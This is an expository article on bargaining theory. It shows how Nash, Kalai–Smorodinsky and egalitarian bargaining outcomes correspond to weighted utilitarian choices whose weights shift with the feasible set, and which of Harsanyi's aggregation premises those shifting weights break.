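# Bargaining solutions as weighted utilitarian choices whose weights depend on the options

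## Feasible sets, bargaining solutions and Harsanyi's fixed weights

A bargaining solution is a rule for choosing what several parties will do when all of them can gain by cooperating but each prefers different terms. The mathematician John Nash founded the modern theory of such rules in 1950. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a related theorem about what a group's preferences must look like if the group chooses among risky options as consistently as a rational individual does. Both theories apply to composite agents, which are made up of several parties with their own preferences, such as a couple, a federation or one mind with several aims. Both also describe the parties' preferences with the same kind of number.

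### Utility over lotteries

A utility is a number that represents one party's preferences over lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, construct utilities for a person who likes bananas best, coconuts least and strawberries somewhere in between. They assign utility 1 to the banana and 0 to the coconut. The strawberry's utility is the probability s at which the person is indifferent between a strawberry for certain and a lottery that gives a banana with probability s and a coconut otherwise. If the person is indifferent when the chance of a banana is 90%, the strawberry has utility 0.9.

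The construction works for anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms. Completeness means that the person can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity means that if they prefer lottery A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Continuity means, roughly, that a small enough chance of a much better or much worse outcome never overturns a strict preference. Independence, which will matter most in what follows, means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never reverses the preference between them. For example, a person who prefers a strawberry to an apple must also prefer a coin toss between a strawberry and a coconut to one between an apple and a coconut. Given these axioms, the utility of a lottery equals its expected utility, which is the sum of its outcomes' utilities weighted by the outcomes' probabilities.

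Another pair of fruits could have served as the ends of the scale instead of banana and coconut. Every number u would then become au + b, where a is positive, and the new numbers would describe the same preferences, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures with a different zero and size of degree. The zero and unit of a person's utility scale are therefore arbitrary, and the axioms give no common unit for two different people. If a strawberry has utility 0.9 for Ann and 0.5 for Bob, this doesn't mean that Ann would enjoy it more. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, finds two camps in bargaining theory. Some solutions treat each person's zero and unit as arbitrary, while others assume a common scale, such as willingness to pay.

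### The feasible set and the disagreement point

A graph can show each joint option for two people as a point, with person 1's utility on the horizontal axis and person 2's on the vertical axis. The feasible set, S, is the set of all pairs of expected utilities the two can jointly reach, including through lotteries. The disagreement point, d, marks the utilities they get if they reach no agreement. It usually lies towards the lower left of S, since most agreements worth discussing are better for both. The upper-right edge of S is the Pareto frontier, the set of feasible points at which neither person can gain without the other losing. The frontier slopes downwards, and two sensible bargainers disagree only about which point on it to choose.

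Lotteries make the feasible set convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points of the set stays inside it. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the example of a couple deciding between the park and the movies. If they agree to toss a coin, each partner's utility from the toss is the average of that partner's utilities from the two outings, so the toss lies halfway along the line between the two outings. Lotteries with other probabilities give the other points on the line.

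In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), Nash worked through a barter between two men, Bill and Jack, who own nine objects between them and have no money. Each man's utility for a collection is the sum of his utilities for the objects in it. The nine objects can be divided in 512 ways, so plotting Bill's utility against Jack's for each division gives at most 512 points. Lotteries over the divisions fill the gaps between the points to make a polygon. Nash set the utility of no trade at zero for both men, so each man's utility measures his gain from trading.

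Once the researcher has specified the feasible set S and the disagreement point d, the theory makes no further use of the objects being bargained over. Kıbrıs notes that two negotiations with the same S and d get the same solution, however different they are in substance. Critics have long complained about this. A bargaining solution is a rule that assigns one point of S to every pair (S, d). It can be used to predict what bargainers will do, as Nash intended, or to advise an arbitrator.

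### Three bargaining solutions

The Nash solution is the feasible point that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point, (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂), among points where neither does worse than at disagreement. In the barter, Bill gives Jack the book, the whip, the ball and the bat in exchange for the pen, the toy and the knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product is 60, and no feasible point has a larger one.

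Multiplying gains looks like an odd thing to do, and Nash did not defend it directly. He laid down conditions that a reasonable solution should meet and proved that only this one meets them all. In their usual modern form there are four:

1. The outcome lies on the Pareto frontier.
2. If the problem looks the same after the two parties swap places, they get equal utilities (symmetry).
3. A change in the zero or the unit of anyone's utility makes no difference to which real outcome the parties choose (scale invariance).
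4. If some options disappear but the chosen one remains, the parties still choose it (contraction consistency).

Nash numbered only three conditions on the solution, because scale invariance was already built into the utility theory he started from. Contraction consistency has drawn most of the criticism. It used to be called "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, prefers a more neutral label because the old one presupposes that the lost options were irrelevant. Nash expressed misgivings about the condition in 1953. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa objected a few years later that the removed options can lie mainly on one party's side, and that the outcome should then perhaps change.

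That objection leads to a different rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky 1975) keeps the other three conditions but replaces contraction consistency with a monotonicity condition, under which you should not end up worse off if the feasible set grows while the other party's best possible gain stays the same. A party's best possible gain is the most it could get without pushing anyone below the disagreement point. For two parties, only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies all four conditions. It is the frontier point at which both parties get the same fraction of their best possible gains. Bill's best possible gain is 18 and Jack's is 8.5, and the solution gives each of them about 62% of that, or 11.2 for Bill and 5.3 for Jack. The trade is the same as before, except that Jack now keeps the knife with a probability of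 about 14%.

The egalitarian solution is the highest feasible point at which all parties' gains are equal on a given scale. On the scales Nash used for the barter, both men gain 6.75, and Jack keeps the knife seven times out of eight. The solution depends on the scale, as Kıbrıs shows with a negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country over a tariff rate t between 0 and 1. The Union's utility is 1 − t, the candidate's is t, and both get 0 if the talks fail. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all put the tariff at one half. Doubling the Union's utility numbers doesn't change what the Union wants, and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky tariffs stay at one half, but the egalitarian tariff moves to two thirds. Equal gains therefore make sense only if there is already a way to compare one party's gains with another's.

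### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, started from a group that has preferences of its own over lotteries. The theorem has three premises:

- Each individual's preferences satisfy the expected-utility axioms.
- The group's preferences satisfy them too, independence included.
- The group respects unanimity: if everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, and someone strictly prefers it, the group prefers it.

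It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. For two people,

W(p) = λ₁u₁(p) + λ₂u₂(p) + constant, for every lottery p,

where the weights λ₁ and λ₂ are positive. The unanimity premise applies ex ante, before anyone knows how the lottery will come out. The theorem also takes for granted that everyone uses the same probabilities; Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, explain how it breaks down when people with different tastes also hold different beliefs.

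The weighted sum applies to every lottery, so the group uses the same pair of weights in every choice. The ratio of the weights works like an exchange rate. If λ₁ is twice λ₂, the group will take one unit of utility from person 1 whenever that brings person 2 more than two units, whether the choice concerns dinner, a house purchase or a will. On the two-person plot, the group's indifference curves are parallel straight lines. The group picks the feasible point on the highest line, and changing the feasible set doesn't change the lines' slope.

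The theorem does not determine what the weights should be. A group that consistently counts person 1 a thousand times as heavily as person 2 meets all three premises. The weights also have no meaning apart from the utility scales. If all of person 1's utilities are doubled and λ₁ is halved, the group's preferences are unchanged. Harsanyi later suggested choosing the units so that the weights are equal, but as Mongin and Pivato point out, no premise of the theorem supports that step. Once the scales are set, however, the premises do require the weights to stay fixed. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, state the condition under which only one set of weights is possible: for each individual, there must be some pair of lotteries between which that individual has a preference and everyone else is indifferent.

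Harsanyi presented the result as a foundation for utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best outcome has the greatest total welfare. Amartya Sen and others replied that numbers derived from choices among lotteries need not measure welfare. The formula holds even if they are right, and it applies well beyond ethics. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, lists collectives to which it might apply, including families, the European Union, a person torn between moral theories, and an AI agent that acts for several humans. Hänni adds that it is far from obvious how, or whether, the theorem applies to some collectives on the list, and that some may have preferences that none of their parts hold.

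### Two option sets

Two feasible sets are enough to connect bargaining with Harsanyi's theorem. In both, utilities are non-negative and the disagreement point is d = (0, 0).

- Set A contains the points with u₁² + u₂² ≤ 1.
- Set B contains the points with u₁² + (u₂/3)² ≤ 1.

Set A is a quarter disc in which each person can get at most 1. Set B is the same shape stretched upwards, so person 2 can get up to 3 while person 1 can still get at most 1.

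The two people and their utility scales are the same in both sets, but the options differ. Multiplying person 2's utilities by three would also turn A into B, but without changing the options. Person 2's utility is 0 for disagreement in both cases and 1 for person 2's best outcome in A. A utility of 3 for person 2's best outcome in B then means that person 2 is indifferent between the best outcome in A for certain and a one-in-three chance of the best outcome in B, with disagreement otherwise. The 3 is a measure of person 2's prospects in B relative to those in A, and involves no comparison with person 1.

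Set A is symmetric, and all three bargaining solutions give each person about 0.71. In set B, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give about (0.71, 2.12). Person 1 gets the same as in set A, and person 2 gets all the benefit of the better options. The egalitarian solution gives each person about 0.95.

A group of Harsanyi's kind that weights the two people equally on these scales maximizes u₁ + u₂ in both sets. In set A it chooses (0.71, 0.71), the same point as the bargainers. In set B it chooses about (0.32, 2.85), well away from all three bargaining solutions, because near those solutions each unit person 1 gives up brings person 2 more than one unit.

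Yet each of those bargains, taken alone, also maximizes a weighted sum of the two utilities for some choice of weights, as does any point on the Pareto frontier of a convex set. Harsanyi concluded that a rational group maximizes a weighted sum, so we need to explain how these bargains can conflict with his result.

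## How a bargaining outcome determines the weights it maximizes

The slope of the frontier at the chosen point determines the weights in the sum that a bargain maximizes. That slope usually changes when the options change, so the same bargaining rule can imply different weights in different problems.

### The supporting line

Take a point x on the Pareto frontier and mark the region above and to the right of it, where both people do better than at x. No feasible point lies in that region, since x would otherwise not be on the frontier. The region is convex, and so is the feasible set. A standard theorem of geometry guarantees that a straight line can separate two convex regions that do not overlap. Since x belongs to the feasible set and also sits at the corner of the better region, the line must pass through x. It cannot slope upwards, because it would then cut into the better region. Its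 equation is therefore

λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ = c,

where neither weight is negative. The whole feasible set lies on or below this line, so no feasible point has a larger weighted sum than x. Mathematicians call it a supporting line. With three or more parties a plane or hyperplane takes its place, and the argument stays the same.

The slope of the line is −λ₁/λ₂. Where the frontier is smooth, the supporting line is the tangent, and λ₁/λ₂ is the rate at which person 2 gains utility as person 1 gives it up along the frontier. If person 2 gains three units for each unit person 1 gives up, person 1's weight is three times person 2's. With these weights, a small move along the frontier in either direction leaves the weighted sum unchanged.

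The argument works only if the set of achievable utilities is convex, and lotteries make it convex. Suppose two people have only three options, with utilities (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), and cannot randomize. Neither person can do better than under the third option without making the other worse off, yet that option maximizes no weighted sum. With weights λ₁ and λ₂, its weighted sum is 0.4(λ₁ + λ₂). The other two options have weighted sums of λ₁ and λ₂, and the larger of these is at least 0.5(λ₁ + λ₂). The forum post *Total utilitarianism is fine* notes more generally that points inside a dip in the frontier maximize no weighted sum. Lotteries fill the dip. A coin toss between the first two options gives each person an expected utility of 0.5, so the third option is no longer on the frontier. For cases where the parties cannot randomize, *The Nash Solution for Extended Ntu Sharing Problems*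 extends the Nash solution to non-convex sets by replacing the tangent with a more general construction.

Even in a convex set, one of the weights may have to be zero. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with one unit each of two goods. Person 1 wants only the first good. Person 2's utility is the square root of their amount of the first good plus their amount of the second. Giving person 1 all of the first good and person 2 all of the second is on the frontier, and both have utility 1. But if person 1 hands over 0.0001 of the first good, person 2 gains 0.01, a hundred times as much, and the ratio is higher for smaller gifts. For any positive weight on person 2, some gift is small enough to raise the weighted sum, so the outcome maximizes the sum only with weights 1 and 0. With those weights, though, throwing the second good away wouldn't change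 the sum. Che and colleagues therefore maximize in rounds, first with the weights 1 and 0 and then, among the tied outcomes, with positive weights for both people. They prove that an outcome is on the frontier exactly when some such sequence leads to it, and that the sequence never needs more rounds than there are parties.

### The weights at the Nash solution

The Nash solution never needs a zero weight, and its weights have a simple formula. The Nash point x maximizes the product of the gains, (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂). Since a number's logarithm rises whenever the number does, x also maximizes

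log(u₁ − d₁) + log(u₂ − d₂).

The logarithm of a gain g grows at the rate 1/g. So if the utilities change from x by small amounts Δ₁ and Δ₂, the sum of the logarithms of the gains changes by about Δ₁/(x₁ − d₁) + Δ₂/(x₂ − d₂).

Now take any other feasible point y. Because the feasible set is convex, the parties can move a small fraction of the way from x towards y. That step cannot raise the sum of logarithms, which is already at its maximum, so

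(y₁ − x₁)/(x₁ − d₁) + (y₂ − x₂)/(x₂ − d₂) ≤ 0.

Moving the terms in x to the other side shows that y has no larger a weighted sum than x when the weights are

λᵢ = 1/(xᵢ − dᵢ).

Each party's weight is the reciprocal of its gain. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so they can all be multiplied by the same positive number.

Brangewitz and Gamp (2011), in *Inner Core, Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions and Competitive Payoffs*, use this argument for any number of parties with unequal bargaining powers. Party i's bargaining power bᵢ is an exponent on its gain, so two parties maximize (u₁ − d₁)^b₁ (u₂ − d₂)^b₂. Taking the logarithm turns the exponents into multipliers, and the weight λᵢ is proportional to bᵢ/(xᵢ − dᵢ).

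In percentage terms, the formula means that at the Nash point with equal bargaining powers, raising one person's gain by 1% lowers the other's by at least 1%. If person 1 has twice person 2's bargaining power, the outcome moves to a point where raising person 1's gain by 1% lowers person 2's by at least 2%. Matveenko, in *Bargaining Powers, a Surface of Weights*, derives this property for smooth frontiers and gives a way to check it with a ruler. If the axes are drawn through the disagreement point and the tangent at the Nash point is extended to meet both, the Nash point is halfway along the resulting segment when powers are equal. When powers are unequal, it divides the segment in the ratio of the powers and lies closer to the stronger party's axis.

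When bargaining powers are equal, multiplying each person's gain by their weight gives the same number for everyone. The outcome is then both efficient and fair by the same weights. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley used this coincidence as the basis for a theory of where weights come from.

### The numbers for sets A and B

In set B the Nash gains are 0.707 and 2.121. Their reciprocals are 1.414 and 0.471, so the weights are in the ratio 3:1. The table gives the weights for this and several other outcomes in the two sets.

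| Set | Disagreement point | Rule | Outcome | λ₁ : λ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | Nash | (0.707, 0.707) | 1 : 1 |
| B | (0, 0) | Nash | (0.707, 2.121) | 3 : 1 |
| B | any | Equal weights | (0.316, 2.846) | 1 : 1 |
| B | (0, 0) | Egalitarian | (0.949, 0.949) | 9 : 1 |
| A | (0.4, 0) | Nash | (0.814, 0.581) | 1.40 : 1 |
| A | (0, 0) | Nash, b₁ = 2b₂ | (0.816, 0.577) | 1.41 : 1 |

Each outcome has the higher weighted sum under its own weights and the lower one under the other outcome's weights. In B, the sum 3u₁ + u₂ is 4.24 at the Nash point and 3.79 at the equal-weights point. The plain sum u₁ + u₂ is 2.83 at the Nash point and 3.16 at the equal-weights point.

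A high weight doesn't mean that someone did well in the bargain. Person 1 has three times person 2's weight in B but gets exactly what they got in A. In B, giving up a little of person 1's utility adds so much to person 2's that a group maximizing the weighted sum chooses the Nash point only with this 3-to-1 weighting.

The weights can also change when every option stays the same. Suppose the two people face set A, but person 1 now has a fallback worth 0.4. On the circle that bounds A, the tangent at (u₁, u₂) has weights in the ratio u₁ : u₂. The Nash weights are in the ratio 1/(u₁ − 0.4) : 1/u₂. Setting the two ratios equal gives u₁(u₁ − 0.4) = u₂², and since u₂² = 1 − u₁², this becomes

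2u₁² − 0.4u₁ − 1 = 0.

The positive solution is u₁ ≈ 0.814, which gives u₂ ≈ 0.581. Person 1 gets more utility than before, but gains only 0.414 over the fallback. Person 2 gains 0.581, and the weights are 1.40:1.

In the last row of the table, person 1 has no fallback but twice the bargaining power, which gives almost the same outcome and weights. Someone who knew only the outcome and the weights could hardly tell the two cases apart.

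### Units, kinks and straight edges

Weights are partly arbitrary because utility scales are arbitrary. Suppose we measure person 2's utility in units three times as large, which divides all of person 2's numbers by three. The plot of B now looks like A's original plot, and the Nash weights in B become 1:1. The two people still choose the same option as before. But the new unit applies to A as well, where the weights go from 1:1 to 1:3. With the disagreement point at (0, 0) in both sets, person 1's relative weight is three times as high in B as in A whatever the units, so no choice of units can make the weights equal in both sets.

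Where the frontier has a kink, many lines can support the same point. In the Nash trade between Bill and Jack, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the formula gives Jack 12/5, or 2.4, times Bill's weight, but any ratio between 2 and 3 would support the same trade. The ball, which Jack receives, is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so returning it raises the weighted sum only if Jack's weight is less than twice Bill's. The knife, which Bill receives, is worth 6 to Bill and 2 to Jack, so leaving it with Jack raises the sum only if Jack's weight is more than three times Bill's. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), a study of how agents with no means of contact might cooperate, also notes that an outcome has a unique set of weights where the frontier is smooth, but that several sets fit at a kink.

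A straight stretch of frontier causes the opposite problem, since many outcomes share one set of weights. If Jack's gain has exactly three times the weight of Bill's, the weighted sum is the same whoever gets the knife. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions both give Jack the knife with some probability, so both lie on the straight edge that starts at the Nash trade. Bill's gain plus three times Jack's is 27 at all three solutions, so a group that maximized this sum would have no reason to prefer one of them to another.

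Critics of utilitarianism often raise this case. *Total utilitarianism is fine* discusses a version in which Alice gets 1 unit of utility per kilogram of some good and Bob gets 2. Depending on the weights, maximizing a weighted sum means giving everything to Alice, giving everything to Bob, or choosing any split at all. If the fallback is that both get nothing, the Nash solution splits one kilogram equally. The weights that support this split are 2 for Alice and 1 for Bob, and at those weights every other split is just as good. The post dismisses the criticism as an artefact of the example, because real people benefit less from each extra kilogram, which makes the frontier curve, and because Alice's and Bob's utility functions should already include any concern for sharing. This is a fair reply about divisible goods, but it is weaker for the knife. Expected utility is linear in probability,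 so the edge is straight however Bill and Jack feel about knives, unless they care about the lottery itself.

### Weighted geometric averages

A rule that multiplies gains can choose a single point even on a straight edge. Consider the weighted geometric average

G = (u₁ − d₁)^ψ₁ (u₂ − d₂)^ψ₂,

where the geometric weights ψ₁ and ψ₂ are positive and add up to 1. This is the Nash product with bargaining powers under another name, and the ordinary Nash solution has ψ₁ = ψ₂ = ½. If Alice and Bob use geometric weights of 0.7 and 0.3, they divide the kilogram 70 to 30.

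A result parallel to the supporting-line argument holds for geometric averages. If every party gains at a frontier point x, and positive linear weights λ support that point, then x also maximizes G for the geometric weights

ψᵢ = λᵢ(xᵢ − dᵢ) / [λ₁(x₁ − d₁) + λ₂(x₂ − d₂)].

Along the supporting line, G has a single highest point, where ψᵢ/(uᵢ − dᵢ) is proportional to λᵢ. That point is x when each party's geometric weight ψᵢ is its share of the total weighted gain at x. The rest of the feasible set lies on or below the line, so no feasible point gives a higher G. Brangewitz and Gamp prove the conversion between linear and geometric weights in both directions, except where someone gains nothing. Linear weights can support such a point, but no geometric average with positive weights selects it, because the product there is zero. Che and colleagues obtain the same formula and extend it to outcomes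 with zero weights by letting the parties bargain in rounds.

Rearranging the formula gives

λ₁/λ₂ = (ψ₁/ψ₂) × (x₂ − d₂)/(x₁ − d₁).

If the geometric weights stay constant, the linear weights must change whenever the ratio of the gains changes. From A to B, the Nash solution keeps its geometric weights at ½ and ½ while person 2's gain triples, so the linear weights go from 1:1 to 3:1.

Harsanyi's group, which always weights the two people equally in a linear sum, has geometric weights that change with the options, whereas the Nash bargainers' geometric weights stay constant. The group's geometric weights are ½ and ½ in set A. In B, with (0, 0) as the disagreement point, its gains are 0.316 and 2.846, so its geometric weights are 0.1 and 0.9. Neither kind of weight stays constant under the egalitarian solution, whose linear weights in B are 9:1 and whose geometric weights are 0.9 and 0.1.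 Calling a rule's weights "fixed" is therefore incomplete without specifying whether they are linear, as in Harsanyi's theorem, or geometric.

### Describing an outcome and justifying it

Linear weights calculated from an outcome can still be useful. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* gives an example in which Alice has 10 units of a resource, Bob has 5, and each can produce utility for either person. Each unit of Alice's utility takes 1 unit of the resource. Someone who has already produced x units of Bob's utility needs x units of the resource to produce the next one. If each produces only their own utility, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16. In the Nash solution, each spends about 1.85 on Bob's utility, so Alice gets about 11.3 and Bob gets about 3.84.

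The supporting weights count Bob's utility about 1.92 times as heavily as Alice's. Once both know that number, each can maximize the same weighted sum with their own resources, and they will reach the Nash outcome without further coordination. They have to use the same weights, though. If Alice used a weight of 1 for Bob and Bob used 3, the last unit of Bob's utility that Alice produced would reduce her own utility by 1, while the last unit Bob produced would reduce hers by 3. Both could then gain if Alice produced a little more of Bob's utility and Bob produced a little less.

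The number 1.92 came from the bargain, however, and choosing weights first is riskier. One proposal scales everyone's utilities to have the same variance across the options and then adds them up. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* tests it on a case with four possible outcomes, worth (0, 0), (−3, −1), (−1, 3) and (−4, 2) to the two players. If each player does what is best for themselves, they get (0, 0). The variances are already equal, so the proposal selects the outcome with the largest plain sum, (−1, 3). Player 1 does worse there than with no deal, and so would have no reason to join. Player 1 can end up at zero only if the weights count player 1 at least three times as heavily as player 2.

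Supporting weights do not make an outcome fair or rational, because every efficient outcome has them, including one that a person obtained by threats. In set A, the weights are 1.40:1 whether person 1's fallback of 0.4 came from savings or blackmail. Showing that weights exist for each feasible set also does not establish Harsanyi's conclusion, which requires the same weights for every set and for gambles over which set the group will face.

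Climate economists have long disputed weights of this kind. Several models choose carbon policy by maximizing a weighted sum of the utilities of the world's regions. Equal weights would favour huge transfers from rich regions to poor ones, because an extra dollar adds more utility where people have less. Modellers prevent this with Negishi weights, named after the economist Takashi Negishi, which are the reciprocals of each region's marginal utility of consumption. Stanton (2010) explains in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* that they run the model once without trade or transfers, calculate the weights from the result and then run it again with those weights. If utility is the logarithm of consumption, a region whose people consume ten times as much gets ten times the weight. An extra dollar then adds the same amount to the weighted sum everywhere, so redistribution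 brings no gain. Stanton objects that the weights "freeze the current distribution of income" and that most users of the models don't know about them. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (Lang, 2025) sets out the usual defence, that the weighted sum is only a device for finding a market equilibrium, and concludes that the result cannot in general count as the best outcome for social welfare. When Lang weights everyone equally but still allows no transfers, the best uniform carbon price for 2025 is about 15% higher than under Negishi weights. If prices may also differ between regions, cumulative emissions are 21% lower.

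## Which of Harsanyi's requirements the changing weights break

A group whose weights change from one feasible set to the next cannot satisfy all of Harsanyi's premises. Nash's two bargainers still satisfy the premise about individuals, because each maximizes expected utility. Nash and Harsanyi both assumed independence for each person, but only Harsanyi also assumed it for the group. His premise about the group combines several requirements that a bargaining rule can meet or break separately.

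### Ranking, contraction consistency and independence

A group has a complete and transitive ranking if it can order all pairs of utilities from better to worse, allowing ties but no cycles, and always chooses the highest-ranked pair available. Contraction consistency limits how the group's choice may change when options are removed, and independence limits how its preferences may change when lotteries are mixed.

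A group that always picks the top of one ranking is contraction consistent, since the top option in a set is also the top option in any subset that contains it. The converse can fail, because a contraction-consistent group may still have cyclical preferences. Neither condition implies independence, because a ranking can order every pair of utilities and still put a lottery above both of its prizes.

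Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, points out that economists have used "rational" for two different properties of a bargaining rule. In one literature, a rule is rational if a single ranking explains its choices from every set. Peitler calls a rule rational if the options it selects from each set are exactly the most preferred ones under some expected-utility preference, which may differ from set to set. Harsanyi's group has both properties because it uses the same expected-utility ranking for every set. The Nash solution lacks the second property and has the first only while the disagreement point stays fixed.

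### The Nash solution's single ranking

With the disagreement point at (0, 0), the Nash solution ranks pairs of utilities by their product, u₁u₂. Its choice in set A has a product of 0.5 and its choice in set B has a product of 1.5, so the same ranking also puts the choice in B above the choice in A. Points with equal products form a hyperbola. In Nash's diagram of Bill and Jack's barter, the solution is the point where one of these hyperbolas touches the feasible set.

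At the point (u₁, u₂), the hyperbola has slope −u₂/u₁, so the supporting weights are in the ratio u₂ : u₁. The Nash weights are therefore 1:1 in A and 3:1 in B. They differ because the level curves of the Nash product have different slopes at the two outcomes, even though the product ranks outcomes the same way in both problems.

The Nash solution is contraction consistent because it maximizes one ranking. Nash defended this condition by imagining two people who agree on a fair bargain from a large set of options. They should also be willing to agree never to pursue certain other bargains in the set, since this restricts them less. They would then have a smaller set, from which they should choose the same bargain.

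Scale invariance narrows the many forms a ranking could take, as Nakada and Nakamura (2025) show in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*. They allow non-convex feasible sets and rules that select several options. For efficient and continuous rules, they prove that a complete and transitive ranking exists exactly when the rule satisfies Arrow's choice axiom, a version of contraction consistency that allows for ties. Under scale invariance, multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number never changes a comparison. If the axes show the logarithms of the utilities, this multiplication shifts every point by the same distance. A continuous ranking unaffected by such shifts must have straight, parallel indifference lines on these axes, so it is a weighted sum of logarithms, or equivalently a weighted product of gains. With symmetry, the weights are equal and the rule is the Nash solution.

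### How independence fixes the weights

Independence instead makes the indifference lines straight and parallel on the ordinary axes. Suppose a group is indifferent between two points, x and y. Mixing each of them with y shows that every lottery between x and y is as good as y, so all points on the line segment from x to y are equally good. Mixing x and y each half and half with any third point z gives two more equally good points, and the segment between them is parallel to the first and half as long. Repeating the argument with other points and proportions gives parallel indifference lines everywhere. Their common slope fixes the ratio of the weights, so Harsanyi's group cannot use different weights in different sets.

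The Nash ranking must break independence somewhere because its indifference curves are hyperbolas, not straight lines. An example has three single options with utilities A′ = (4, 1), B′ = (2, 2.1) and C′ = (0, 4), and the disagreement point at (0, 0).

| Option | Expected utilities | Product |
|---|---|---|
| A′ | (4, 1) | 4 |
| B′ | (2, 2.1) | 4.2 |
| Half A′, half C′ | (2, 2.5) | 5 |
| Half B′, half C′ | (1, 3.05) | 3.05 |

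B′ ranks above A′, but mixing each with C′ reverses the order. C′ gives person 1 nothing and person 2 a great deal. Adding a chance of C′ shrinks person 1's expected gain, and the Nash ranking puts a higher relative weight on a person whose gain is smaller. A′ is better for person 1, so it moves ahead. Any chance of C′ above about 2.4% reverses the order.

A group with fixed weights cannot reverse its preference in this way. It prefers A′ to B′ if 4λ₁ + λ₂ is greater than 2λ₁ + 2.1λ₂, that is, if λ₁/λ₂ exceeds 0.55. When the group compares the two mixtures, C′ adds the same amount to both sums, so the threshold is still 0.55.

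Peitler gives a simpler example, in which an arbitrator must give an indivisible item to one of two people. The two allocations have utilities (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each has a product of zero. A coin toss gives each person an expected utility of 0.5, so its product is 0.25 and the Nash ranking puts it above both allocations. Under expected utility, the arbitrator's value for the toss is the average of the values of the two allocations, which can't be higher than both. The toss can also rank higher when no utility is zero. If the allocations had utilities (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), each would have a product of 0.5, and the toss would have a product of about 0.56.

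Nash knew that his rule could recommend such tosses, and he noted that a fair bargain might be an agreement to let chance decide who gains. People disagree about whether a group can reasonably prefer the toss, but Harsanyi's independence premise rules out that preference.

### Why Kalai–Smorodinsky has no single ranking

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also recommends the coin toss, but it breaks a more basic requirement than independence. Suppose two people can divide one unit of utility in any way, so the feasible set is the triangle u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1, with the disagreement point at (0, 0). Each person can gain at most 1, and the solution is (1/2, 1/2).

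Suppose a restriction prevents person 1 from getting more than 1/2. Person 1's best possible gain falls to 1/2 and person 2's remains 1, so person 2 must get twice as much as person 1. The solution moves to (1/3, 2/3), although (1/2, 1/2) is still available. The Nash solution stays at (1/2, 1/2), because removing points where the product of the two gains is smaller doesn't affect it.

No ranking can account for both Kalai–Smorodinsky choices. In the full triangle, the rule selects (1/2, 1/2) when (1/3, 2/3) is available, and in the capped triangle it selects (1/3, 2/3) when (1/2, 1/2) is available. Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, expresses the rule as maximizing the smaller of the two ratios u₁/b₁ and u₂/b₂, where b₁ and b₂ are the best utilities each person can get in the current set. In the full triangle, the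 smaller ratio is 1/2 at (1/2, 1/2) and 1/3 at (1/3, 2/3). In the capped triangle, it is still 1/2 at the first point but 2/3 at the second. Removing options changed b₁, which changed how the rule compares the remaining options.

The linear weights don't show this failure, because both points lie on the same straight edge and weights of 1:1 support them in both triangles.

Luce and Raiffa's objection to contraction consistency applies to the cap, since every option the cap removes gave person 1 more than 1/2. Nakamura studies a weaker condition that allows the outcome to change in such cases. It requires the choice to stay the same only if the two parties' best utilities equal each other both before and after the removal. In the capped triangle the best utilities are 1/2 and 1, so the weaker condition does not apply. Together with standard conditions, the weaker condition permits a family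 of rules ranging from the Nash solution to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

### When bargains reveal a group preference

Economists often infer a consumer's preferences from purchases. Someone who buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another reveals a preference for the first. Peters and Wakker (1991), in *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives and Revealed Group Preferences*, apply this idea to bargaining. They consider rules that choose one point from every closed, bounded and convex set of positive utilities, with the disagreement point fixed at (0, 0). An outcome x is revealed preferred to y if the rule chooses x from some set that also contains y.

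They prove that a rule is contraction consistent exactly when its choices maximize some pairwise preference, though that preference may be cyclical. They give a three-person rule under which (2, 1, 1) beats (1, 1, 2), which beats (1, 2, 1), which beats (2, 1, 1). The rule favours person 1 when person 2 gets 1 either way, person 3 when person 1 does, and person 2 when person 3 does. Because of this cycle, the group has no best outcome among the three.

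For two people, efficiency and contraction consistency rule out cycles of up to three outcomes, though longer ones can still occur. If the rule is also continuous, so that small changes in the feasible set cause only small changes in the choice, no cycles can occur. A continuous and efficient two-person rule is then contraction consistent exactly when it maximizes some numerical group utility. With three or more people, these conditions don't rule out all cycles, so Peters and Wakker have to assume directly that there are none. The Nash solution has no cycles for any number of people, because it maximizes a product.

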